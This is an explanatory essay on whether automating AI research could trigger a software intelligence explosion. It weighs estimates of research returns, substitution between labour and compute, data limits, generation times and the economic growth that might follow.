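The truth is probably in between, because companies also use ideas from outside. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a technique that was inspired by work in computer vision and is also used in the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. But many other computer vision papers have done nothing for language models, so counting all of them would be wrong too. Since academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, leaving academics out makes r look too low.

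Research also depends on chips. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that combined the growth of OpenAI's staff with the growth of its computing, giving computing about two-thirds of the weight. These combined inputs grew slightly faster than algorithmic efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96. Their estimate for language models was 1.89 when they measured effort by counting papers, so changing the measure roughly halved r and moved it below the threshold of one. They also calculate that if computing for experiments stopped growing while AI labour multiplied, r would effectively be a third as large, which would put all their estimates below one.

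### Why algorithmic progress is hard to measure

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from how much computing a model needs to reach a fixed score. The estimate depends on which score they choose, how large the models are, and whether they measure the computing used to train a model or to run it. The feedback loop depends on the computing needed to run AI, because that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support, but most of the long records are about training.

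Tadepalli combines four measures of progress. Dividing each by the same growth in research staff shows how much r depends on the choice of measure.

| Measure of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, only the gains that do not depend on a model's scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |
| Training image-recognition systems | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
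| Running open-weight language models | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |

The lowest figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depended on how much computing went into the model. If that is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms also required more chips, and a self-improvement loop with a fixed stock of chips could not be relied on to repeat it.

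Tadepalli put half the weight on the cost of running models and a sixth on each of the other three measures, which gave an r of 1.07. There is good reason for this, because the cost of running AI is what matters for the loop. But the cost figure comes from a small number of models over a short period, between April 2024 and November 2025. Equal weights for all four measures would have given an r of 0.92, so the weighting alone decides whether the central estimate is above or below one.

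Other sources do not settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, close to Tadepalli's combined figure. But they also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain, which would raise r to about 2.7.

Better statistics alone would not fix these problems. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research effort should at least explain the data better than an equation in which λ is zero, meaning that effort makes no difference. They found that often no available measure passes this test. Research effort surely does matter, so the failure shows how little information the data contain.

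Even a precise estimate from the past might not apply to a takeoff. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones designed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. A takeoff could multiply the research workforce by a thousand within a few years. With λ at 0.6, the equation implies that a millionfold increase in researchers would immediately make progress about 4,000 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

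### What the two intuitions assume about r

Whether AI progress runs away or fades depends on how λ compares with β, but people on both sides often cite evidence that doesn't compare them. Examples of ideas getting harder to find show only that β is above zero. Examples of AI speeding up research show only that more AI labour helps, so λ is above zero. Both conditions hold in both versions of the ten-doubling example.

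The runaway view assumes that r will be above one when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that it will stay there long enough to matter. No amount of research can push algorithms past their physical limits, so r must eventually fall to zero. Forethought sees no good reason to expect those limits to be only slightly above human ability, because humans were merely the first species clever enough to do science. If r is gradually falling, the sooner AI can take over the research, the more likely acceleration is.

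People who expect progress to fade assume that r will already be below one by then. Chess gives this assumption some support, as does the possibility that past progress relied on a growing supply of chips. But most measurements for AI have central values above one, so anyone confident that progress will fade needs a reason to think those measurements are too high. Anyone confident of a runaway has to explain why a fixed supply of chips would not push r below one. Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 is consistent with both views, and the data are too weak to rule out either.

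Fading progress could still be fast. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7, the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. AI software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Forethought considers this roughly similar to the current yearly pace of AI progress from better software and more chips combined.

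## Can one scarce input stop the loop?

In Jones's equation, research depends only on labour, so a company that can multiply its AI researchers can multiply its research. People who expect a bottleneck reply that research also needs inputs AI cannot multiply at will. Cunningham and colleagues list five that could run short: human labour for tasks AI does badly, data, chips to run AI researchers, chips for experiments, and chips to train new models. How much a shortage matters depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one.

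### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it cannot. A removal firm that is short of large vans can use more small ones, but extra vans of any size are useless without drivers.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If a company always picks the cheapest mix of two inputs, σ is the percentage by which the ratio between them changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcer one limits output. Between zero and one, adding more of the plentiful input raises output, but only up to a ceiling if the scarce input stays fixed. At one or above, output can keep growing without a ceiling even if the scarce input stays fixed.

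The bottleneck intuition is therefore the claim that σ is below one for an input AI cannot supply. If so, there is a ceiling, but it might be so high that it hardly matters.

### The last tenth

One common version of the argument is that AI will do most research tasks but not all of them, and the rest will hold everything back. Tadepalli derives the ceiling for this case. Suppose AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, AI labour is unlimited, and σ between tasks is below one. Research output then cannot exceed what people would produce on their own, multiplied by:

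(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human work as before. At a σ of zero, total output rises only as much as output on the task that grows least, so it can reach at most ten times the human-only level. At a higher σ, the extra AI work on the other tasks partly makes up for the limited human work on these. For example, very thorough testing might compensate for mediocre judgement about which ideas to test.

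| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | About 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | About 130,000 times |

The prediction that the last tenth will hold research back is right in every column, because every ceiling is finite. But a tenfold ceiling and a 370-fold ceiling would lead to very different takeoffs, and nobody can tell which to expect without knowing σ.

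Nobody has measured σ between research tasks. The value of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy. Tadepalli notes that such models rely on studies of how whole economies replace workers with machines. GATE's range for σ is 0.17 to 0.83. With 90% of tasks automated, that range would put the ceiling anywhere from 16 to roughly 760,000 times human-only output.

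A company could get close to some of these ceilings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading company's chips could supply the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If AI labour were a thousand times human labour, σ were 0.5 and AI could do 90% of the tasks, research output would be about 92 times the human-only level, close to the limit of 100 times.

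Progress would speed up by less than research output grows, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, as in the ten-doubling example, a hundredfold increase in research output makes progress about 16 times as fast, and a tenfold increase makes it about four times as fast.

### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

Any fixed ceiling on research output eventually ends the acceleration, because output stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. But the ceiling rises as AI learns to do more of the research tasks. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, shows how fast the ceiling would have to rise for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers.

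The model separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing on research tasks it has already mastered. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

If only efficiency improves, AI writes code ever more cheaply, but people still have to choose which ideas to pursue. The tasks that only people can do eventually limit everything else. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

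Now suppose only capability improves, and the company's chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. As AI learns new tasks, those 1,000 spread over more of the work, but their number stays the same, so progress keeps slowing as ideas get harder to find. Efficiency and capability therefore cannot replace each other.

Each condition works like the threshold for r. For progress to accelerate in the long run, a doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double both the AI labour that the chips supply and the ceiling set by human-only tasks, so the lower of the two returns determines the outcome.

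Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the earlier table of published values of r. Capability was harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead used the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

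To convert a time horizon into a share of research work, we need to know how many working hours go into tasks of each length. Tadepalli estimated this from METR's test tasks, assuming that AI masters shorter tasks before longer ones. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Each doubling of research effort then shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold, which is 3.45 doublings and far more than the one required.

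These figures suggest that the last tenth is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because AI would keep taking over parts of it. With Tadepalli's other numbers unchanged, the return on capability would be about 1.35 even if σ were zero.

The 60% figure is fragile, though. It comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to every task longer than one hour lowers the figure to about 30%. The return on capability would then be about 1.4, or about 0.5 if σ were also zero. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

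To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli gave each of six inputs a range of plausible values and drew from these ranges at random 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The evidence is too noisy and too focused on the past to support a precise probability. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, which makes it the more likely obstacle.

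The model leaves out some possibilities. It assumes that people always do some of the tasks. If AI could do them all, the limit people impose would disappear and only efficiency would matter. The model also treats better-than-human judgement about research directions only as higher efficiency. It includes the computing needed to run AI researchers but not the computing needed for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

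### Computing for experiments

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace the computing used for experiments. Their σ therefore describes substitution between labour and computing, not between research tasks. They gathered 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, computing and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

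Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded as prices changed. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to staff, σ is above one when companies respond by using over 10% more computing per employee, and below one when the increase is smaller. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and computing strong substitutes. AI researchers could then make up for a fixed stock of chips, perhaps by designing better experiments.

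That calculation treats all computing for research as equally useful. But a test on a small model may not show whether an idea works in the largest ones, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, counting instead how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would contribute nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew.

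The two answers differ because the price of computing fell relative to wages while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If the relevant price is that of computing, they were switching to it from labour as it became cheaper. If it is that of a large experiment, they spent more as experiments became more expensive because extra staff could not replace them.

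Both versions are reasonable but have problems. Including the size of the largest training runs changed the estimate drastically, which should not have happened if only the amount of computing mattered. Calculating chip prices differently also lowers the 2.58 estimate to 0.89, just below the threshold.

The large-experiment version relies on a less well-supported assumption about the data. Companies rarely reveal how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of the computing used for training, for every company and every year, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run had never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong.

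Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below one and the number of chips is fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly one, there is no ceiling, but AI labour counts for less. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes σ is one when it calculates that fixed computing would cut r to about a third.

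The height of the ceiling also matters. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from estimates for the wider economy that put σ at roughly 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and computing have equal weight, these values imply a top speed for AI software progress of between 2 and 100 times today's, however many AI researchers there were.

Davidson, who wrote the article, thinks a limit below ten times is implausible because unlimited AI researchers could stop failing experiments early, learn from smaller ones and optimise every step of the work. A washing-machine factory would gain far less from such changes, so estimates from manufacturing may be misleading. Davidson thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would mean that a shortage of computing power slows a software intelligence explosion only in its later stages. But this argument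 infers σ from an intuition about the top speed, so σ cannot be used to check that intuition.

Davidson also argues from the historical record that large experiments aren't essential to algorithmic progress. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments of that size the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If they were essential, progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. But the growth of the training runs may itself have produced much of that progress, which would weaken the argument.

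In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, called the evidence on computing mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but it is unclear whether this works for everything that matters in the largest models.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Some algorithms save more computing the larger the model is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models that it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend held up to the amounts of computing that companies used in 2023, the LSTM would have needed 352 times as much as an early version of the Transformer.

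They found one other change whose value depends on scale. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data, and correcting this was worth another factor of 3.7 by 2023.

The paper's revised total is a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, about half the earlier figure that Tadepalli used. The revised gain is almost 12 doublings, and more than 10 of them came from the two changes that depend on scale.

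The apparent steady stream of inventions could therefore be mostly a few old ones that yield larger gains each year as companies buy more chips. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers whose design stays the same while their training runs grow. Efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against a standard Transformer.

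Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses projections from the paper to estimate how much algorithmic efficiency would have risen between 2017 and 2025 without the growth in computing. It would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of this smaller gain would have come from the Transformer.

If holding computing fixed halves the rate of algorithmic progress, it also halves r. Every central estimate in the earlier table would then fall below one. Forethought had already halved its own range partly for this reason, so applying both corrections in full would double-count part of the effect.

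Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, whereas leading models have many billions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that their projections go about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. It also argues that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. It points out that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in the computing used for training, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

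The essay's own estimate of software progress is about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. Progress that fast would raise r, while dependence on scale would lower it. On balance, the essay's author came to think a software intelligence explosion less likely, though still possible.

Dependence on scale could also make an explosion more likely. The Forethought notes suggest that each increase in computing may open up a new set of useful algorithms. If so, AI researchers in a takeoff that began with today's large stock of chips might find many that nobody could have discovered in 2017, and past rates of progress would be a poor guide to future ones. But finding them could require large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such an algorithm can look unremarkable in a small test, so AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might overlook the ones they most need.

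### Running out of data

AI models have learned mostly from text on the internet and from human experts. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts may also struggle to provide useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the point at which AI can do AI research. There is plenty of computer code to learn from, for instance, but much less material that shows good judgement about what to study. But Davidson argues that once AI can do AI research, a lack of data would slow the loop without stopping it from accelerating.

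A shortage of data may not stop the loop, because part of software progress is needing less data for the same ability. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. In mathematics and programming, models already generate attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed, which can produce better examples than any person could write. AI research offers similar feedback, since an AI can change a program and measure whether it runs faster.

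Davidson expects two problems to slow the loop. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to create better training examples from scratch instead of collecting them from people. AI will also invent techniques that nobody has written about. Today's models understand the Transformer from millions of articles and programs as well as the paper that introduced it, but no such material would exist for a new technique. Davidson thinks these problems would be fairly minor and would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

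Critics expect much longer delays. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the AI news site Transformer, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that some of the necessary data does not exist. Much knowledge of how to run huge computing clusters or make chips is in the heads of the people who do it. Recording them at work would take months, and the first attempt would probably fail. Reed expects such problems to stretch a takeoff by several years.

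Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds practice environments in which AI models learn by trial and error. He says this work depends heavily on scarce experts and rushing it will "just produce slop". His account is good evidence about how AI companies obtain data now, but it does not show whether AI could take over the experts' role.

The critics' case is stronger for work outside AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Davidson replies that a better learning method would carry over to other fields, as the Transformer did from text to images and sound. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each. But companies might refuse to share the recordings. AI could therefore become far better at AI research well before it could do most other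 jobs.

Davidson argues that the loop would still accelerate, but his argument depends on the obstacle staying the same size. If a lack of data makes every step take 50% longer, each step can still be shorter than the last. In Jones's equation, the delay is a fall in δ, the productivity of each researcher, and that does not affect whether progress speeds up or fades. In the accelerating version of the ten-doubling example, the total time would rise from 7.5 to about 11 times the original length of the first doubling.

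But good data might become harder to produce as AI moves further beyond human knowledge. Each doubling would then require more work than the last, which would act like a higher β. In the same example, if the delay caused by data grew by more than about 7% with each doubling, progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

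## How fast could an accelerating loop go?

Even if no shortage stops the loop, we can't tell from its acceleration alone whether a takeoff would last ten years or ten days. Ord shows that under some reasonable equations for self-improvement, the loop can accelerate without exploding. People often assume that acceleration implies an explosion, partly because it does in the most common equation.

### Acceleration without infinity

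When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, Jones's equation takes this form:

dA/dt = k · A^p

Here k combines the productivity of each researcher with the number of chips, and p is 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this exponent r, but it differs from the returns to research, λ/β. In the accelerating version of the ten-doubling example, the exponent is 1.1 and the returns to research are 1.2. Both are above one exactly when λ is larger than β.

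If p is above one, each doubling of A takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take a finite time. In the ten-doubling example, each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last, so infinitely many would take about 15 times as long as the first. If the first took six months, AI would become infinitely efficient after about seven and a half years. On a graph, the curve would climb towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote.

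A small change to the equation removes the asymptote:

dA/dt = A · log A

The growth rate is now log A, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles. Each doubling still takes less time than the last, but the percentage saved shrinks, and the total time grows without limit. If A starts at 2, it rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 over equal periods. A eventually outgrows any exponential but remains finite at every date.

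This could happen if AI researchers learned from one another, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation for similar reasons, and because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord grants that the equation describes a narrow range of cases, since progress could easily fall below this rate if researchers duplicated work or ideas became harder to find.

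Growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite, so people who see growth rates rising may conclude too quickly that an explosion has begun. Ord imagines a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite. A short record can't rule out an explosion either, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future path.

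### Solomonoff's doublings

The idea that machines doing research could make progress infinite by a particular date is decades old. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every four years, and that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time would fall to two years. As computing got cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

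How soon progress became infinite depended on spending. It took 4.62 years if one year's budget could buy enough machines, at the starting price, to match the whole human field. With a tenth of that budget it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.51 years.

Solomonoff did not take this literally. He remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and expected the scientific community to become at least 100 times larger in about 11 years.

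Ord tells a simpler version. Suppose computing speed takes two years to double, and AI does all the work of making faster computers. After one doubling, the digital researchers also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total time can be finite even if the doublings shorten more slowly than this. By Ord's account, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that it would be enough for the machines' speed to rise with the square of the generation number. The generations would then take 2 years, 6 months, under 3 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If speed rose only in proportion to the generation number, the total would grow without limit.

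Most of the growth in the four-year version comes at the very end. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and the twentieth takes two minutes. In those two minutes, somebody would have to design, manufacture and install computers that are twice as fast.

### Generation time

Solomonoff's equations allow such short doublings because they treat progress as continuous, so every gain immediately helps to produce the next. Real feedback takes time. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker and sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe them well, but in AI research a single step can last months.

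Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Suppose each generation doubles AI's speed, as in the four-year example, but no generation can be shorter than three months. The fifth doubling then takes three months instead of six weeks, and every later doubling also takes three months. From then on, AI's speed grows at a steady rate of 16-fold per year.

| Shortest possible generation | Gain after 3 years | Gain after 4 years | Gain after 5 years |
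|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4-fold | Infinite | Not defined |
| One week | 4-fold | 256-fold | About a billion billion-fold |
| Three months | 4-fold | 32-fold | 512-fold |
| One year | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |

If each generation takes at least some minimum time, however short, growth cannot become infinite by any given date, because only a limited number of generations fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. This is true however large the gains per generation are. But growth can still be absurdly fast, as in the row for one week, where physical limits would stop it long before the fifth year.

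Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would set a legal minimum of this kind. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete that loop at most about four times a year. The rule would not slow improvements a company made with its existing models.

Ord proves a general theorem about loops that advance in steps, or generations. Progress becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. The generations must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and their combined gains must eventually exceed any fixed limit.

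One of Ord's examples shows how sharp this rule is. The generations last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it passes 10^600 in just over two years, but it never becomes infinite because the sum of the generation times grows without limit.

In Ord's other example, the generations shorten very slightly faster, with the nth lasting 1/n^1.01 years. Each adds only a small amount to A, starting with 1, then a half, then a third. A has only about tripled after two years, but it becomes infinite after about 101 years. Whether a curve ever reaches infinity is therefore a very poor guide to how fast it rises before then.

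### How short can a generation get?

The loops in AI research differ greatly in length. Ord estimates that it would take decades to replace extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Improving a model's main training takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work, in seconds.

The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An AI that kept rewriting its own scaffold might make some gains, but Ord expects them to run out quickly if the underlying model stayed the same. AI could greatly shorten the slower loops, but each probably has a minimum duration.

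Training is the most obvious delay for software. If better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a model, a company can train an equally good one in half the time, train a better one in the same time, or split the gain between the two.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration of progress somewhat but not stop it. This is a rough research note, and Forethought is less confident in its methods than usual. The conclusion is consistent with Ord's theorem, because progress can accelerate for a long time without approaching infinity.

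Ord thinks a takeoff might go through several phases. AI ability would first grow exponentially at the pace set by human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, the time between AI generations would shrink and growth would speed up, which is the phase people argue about. Once that time could not shrink any further, growth would be exponential again, but at a much higher rate. It would level off as improvements ran out.

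### The shape of progress depends on the scale

People often remember AI progress as a straight line or an upward curve, but that shape may come from the scale used to measure it. Gains in chess programs, for example, look linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of winning.

But switching between a quantity and its logarithm cannot create or remove an infinity. If the odds of winning became infinite on some date, the Elo rating would too. Ord therefore argues that the choice of scale matters less for whether growth reaches infinity than for whether it is faster than exponential.

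The exception is a scale with a maximum. Suppose an AI fails at 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point each month, so its success rate rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%. The average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 20 in five months, reaches 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. Anyone who tracked only that average would see an explosion, although the AI had merely stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

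Ord warns that time horizons behave somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean that the AI could complete tasks of the kind METR uses, however long they were. The AI might still be bad at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power.

Even infinite algorithmic efficiency would not guarantee unlimited intelligence. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer. For tasks without a clear way to grade the result, Ord doubts that any amount of computing would make today's designs and training methods good enough.

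### How many years in one, and how far?

Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the most useful estimates of speed and size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

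These figures come from a simulation run many times with different values for three uncertain quantities: how much faster progress would become when AI first took over the research, the returns to research, and how much software could still improve before it reached its limits.

The distance to those limits matters more when progress is accelerating, because each doubling takes less time than the last. In the accelerating version of the ten-doubling example, the first doubling takes one month. If software could improve only a thousandfold, the takeoff would end after seven and a half months, but if the limit were much further away, software would become roughly ten million times more efficient within a year.

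Nobody knows where the limit is. Replying to critics on the forum LessWrong, Davidson said he had interviewed people about how AI could become more efficient than the human brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the answers. He agreed that critics could fairly ask for a much wider range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range could also include limits close to the starting point, in which case a takeoff would end early.

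The upper end is especially doubtful. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson, the researcher James Tillman questions an estimate based on Chinchilla scaling. Chinchilla scaling is a Google DeepMind rule for how a language model's performance depends on its size and the amount of training data. Taken to its extreme, the rule implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. If the estimate is too high, a software intelligence explosion has less room to grow.

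Ord adds that a takeoff could stop short of the limits of intelligence itself. It could stop at the best that neural networks or silicon chips can do, or earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. People who imagine a takeoff ending in an all-knowing machine assume that none of these lower limits stops it first.

### Months or days

None of this refutes the intuition that AI progress could accelerate steeply for a while. That requires only that AI shortens the generations for some time while the gains from each one remain substantial. The fact that nothing real grows to infinity does not rule this out, because a curve that stops short of its asymptote may still include a thousandfold improvement. Ord is also not sure that anyone working on the subject expects literal infinity.

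Progress could also be dangerously fast without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. Companies and governments would have that much less time to notice and respond to problems.

A takeoff in days is a much stronger claim. To become a thousand times more efficient in a week, AI software would have to double its efficiency about every 17 hours. If each generation brought one doubling, generations would have to be about 130 times shorter than the three months that Forethought estimated for training a leading model. Even with larger gains per generation, training would have to be much faster, because a single three-month generation takes far longer than a week.

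A takeoff in days therefore requires a loop that runs in hours, improves more than the scaffold, and keeps producing large gains. Nobody has shown that such a loop is possible. It is easier to imagine near the end of a takeoff, after AI has spent months or years shortening the generations, just as Solomonoff's doublings take days only after the first few have taken years.

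## Would faster AI progress mean explosive economic growth?

Even if AI became vastly better at research within months, the economy would not necessarily grow at the same pace. Many technologists expect a takeoff in AI to soon produce a takeoff in income, while many economists expect growth to stay near its long-run rate for decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts AI researchers and company heads, who foresee large effects within decades or even years, with economists who used a model to estimate that output would be only 4% higher by 2040.

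Explosive growth usually means growth about ten times faster than normal. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

The economists' intuition comes from a record of very steady growth. Charles Jones, the economist behind the 1995 equation, points out that growth in the United States has averaged roughly 2% a year for 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he adds that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers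 just to keep growing at 2%.

But none of those technologies could do everything a person can. Anyone who expects growth to stay near 2% has to assume that some essential work will remain hard to automate for a long time. For output to keep pace with AI capability, AI would soon have to do nearly all of that work, or the economy would have to be able to do without the rest.

### Tasks that resist automation

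In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model that shows how automation can continue for a century without speeding up growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu argue over a simple version of it.

Inventing new technology requires many tasks, all of them essential. Ideas get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more hours of work every year. But machines also take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks, which each get about 1% more labour. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%.

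In this model, growth speeds up only if automation does. If machines took over 3% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1%, growth would rise, but it would take more than thirty years to reach 4%.

If machines did all the tasks, people would no longer be a bottleneck. A richer economy could build more machines to do research, and their discoveries would make it richer still. Aghion and his co-authors accepted that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

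### Weak links

Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold everything else back. The idea comes partly from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. The rest of the shuttle could not make up for the failed seals, however good it was.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI did some kinds of work infinitely well and nothing else changed. If that work accounts for a share s of GDP, total GDP is multiplied by:

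(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies the formula to software, all cognitive work and almost the whole economy.

| Work that AI does infinitely well | GDP if σ = 0.3 | GDP if σ = 0.5 | GDP if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
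| Nearly everything (95% of GDP) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would make the economy only 19% larger. If that gain arrived within ten years, it would still nearly double American growth for the decade.

The calculation also leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the workforce in those jobs would double, and the same model would give a gain of about 48%.

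Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration.

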